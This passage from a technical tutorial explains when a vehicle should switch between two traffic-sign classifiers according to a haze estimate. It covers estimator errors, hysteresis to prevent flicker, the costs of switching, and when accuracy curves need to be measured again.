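On the foggy route, switching prevents 0.85 mistakes per 100 signs compared with using B alone. On the clear route, it prevents about one mistake per 1,800 signs compared with using A alone, which hardly justifies switching.

These figures hold only if the van always chooses the right classifier. If it chooses the wrong one for a random 5% of signs, accuracy on the foggy route falls only slightly, to 96.25%. But a haze estimator's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Suppose the estimator always mistakes dense haze for light haze but is otherwise right. The van reads 5% of signs in dense haze, so it still chooses the wrong classifier only 5% of the time, but accuracy falls to 95.35%, worse than using B all the time. The engineer should therefore test the estimator separately at each haze level.

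Using A in dense haze also reduces accuracy far more than using B in clear air. If the van can't distinguish between these conditions, it should use B whenever the chance of dense haze is above 4.8%, the break-even share calculated earlier. B is also the natural choice when the estimator has failed.

A van that switches classifiers still needs a minimum accuracy. With the 90% minimum from the earlier example, it must stop reading signs in dense haze and use B in moderate haze. Switching to A in clear air and light haze then reduces wrong readings from 3.0 to 2.15 per 100 signs.

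### Delay and flicker

Switching between networks can be very fast. Kulkarni, Marda and Vaidhyanathan (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Through QoS-Aware Model Switching*, built an object-detection service that switches between five sizes of the same network. Each switch took less than 0.01 seconds, in which time a van at 50 km/h travels less than 14 cm. *SWITCH* (Marda, Kulkarni and Vaidhyanathan, 2024) describes a test platform for such systems that loads every network into memory at the start so that all of them are ready.

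Most of the delay comes from deciding to switch. Kulkarni and colleagues' system estimates its current state by averaging its last 50 results. In a van taking ten pictures per second, that average would cover five seconds, or 70 m of road, and the van could be well inside a fog bank before it changed networks. A shorter average reacts faster but follows every random variation in the estimates.

If the haze stays near the crossing point, those variations can make the van switch back and forth between the two classifiers. Each switch does little harm by itself, because the classifiers are about equally accurate there. But they tend to misread different signs, so the classification may keep changing as the van approaches a sign, and any later step that combines several frames will receive a mixture of outputs from both classifiers.

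The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold for switching and another for switching back. If the curves cross at a haze strength of 0.2, the van might switch to B above 0.25 and back to A below 0.15. In the straight-line example, this lowers accuracy by at most 1 point while the haze is between those limits. Since switching to B too late is the more dangerous mistake, the engineer could lower both thresholds, or let the van switch to B immediately and return to A only after a minute of clear air.

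*PRAM-R* (2026) tested hysteresis in a system that decides when a self-driving car should use its camera, laser scanner and radar. In simulated stress tests with gradual, sudden and rapidly changing faults, the system switched between sensors 47 times with a single threshold and 6 times with hysteresis. This result is for sensors, not classifiers, but flicker around a threshold has the same cause in both.

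Switching more often can sometimes be worthwhile. Over 25,000 requests, Kulkarni and colleagues' service switched 308 times, while a simpler rule based only on the request rate switched 49 times. Its average response took 0.47 seconds instead of 1.94, with almost the same average confidence. The service switches according to its workload and the networks' confidence, but a system that switches for fog can't rely on confidence in the same way, because fog may make a network overconfident.

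Alternatively, the system can run both classifiers on every picture and use the haze estimate only to decide which answer to accept. This doubles the computing, but it lets the system check how often the two disagree.

The largest cost of switching is probably showing that it is safe. Both classifiers need curves, field checks and a safety argument. The haze estimator needs them too, because its mistakes can now select the wrong classifier. Classifier A must also perform acceptably in somewhat thicker haze than its normal range, in case the switch comes late. Since switching gains only 0.85 points on a foggy route, a company might reasonably spend the money on training one better classifier instead.

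### When to measure the curves again

A change in the weather doesn't make the curves out of date. The engineer can keep them and recalculate the expected accuracy with the new profile. Other changes require more work:

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The classifier's weights, compression or software | Measure every curve again |
| The camera, lens or image processing | Measure the curves with pictures from the new camera, and repeat the field check |
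| The haze estimator | Run the new version on the altered test pictures, and plot accuracy against its estimates |
| The range of conditions, such as thicker fog than any tested | Extend the curves before allowing the system to work there |
| The mix of signs | Recalculate the average from the curves for each class |
| Accuracy on a new labelled sample, at the same haze level | Find the cause first, because measuring again with the old test set may give the same curve |

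Retraining a classifier also affects any monitor that learned from the classifier's old mistakes or internal values. Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor to keep learning from new examples after the detector is retrained. The engineer still needs to test the retrained detector and updated monitor together.

Some changes don't affect the perturbation strengths. Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in how pictures look, such as weather or lighting, from changes in what they show, such as a new kind of object. Accuracy curves cover only changes in how pictures look.

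Suppose a country introduces a new design of speed-limit sign that soon makes up 3% of the signs on the clear route. If classifier A misreads all of them, its accuracy in clear air falls from 99% to 96%. The haze estimator still correctly reports clear air, so the curve still gives 99%. The classifier's output doesn't show that the design is new either, because it is always one of the labels the classifier learned, possibly with high confidence.

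The engineer could detect the problem with a digital map if the van's readings keep disagreeing with it at the same places. Otherwise, they need labelled pictures. The earlier test, with 138 pictures and an alarm at five mistakes, would have about a 70% chance of detecting this fall. The sample needs to include pictures taken in good weather, even though the curve suggests the classifier rarely makes mistakes in those conditions.
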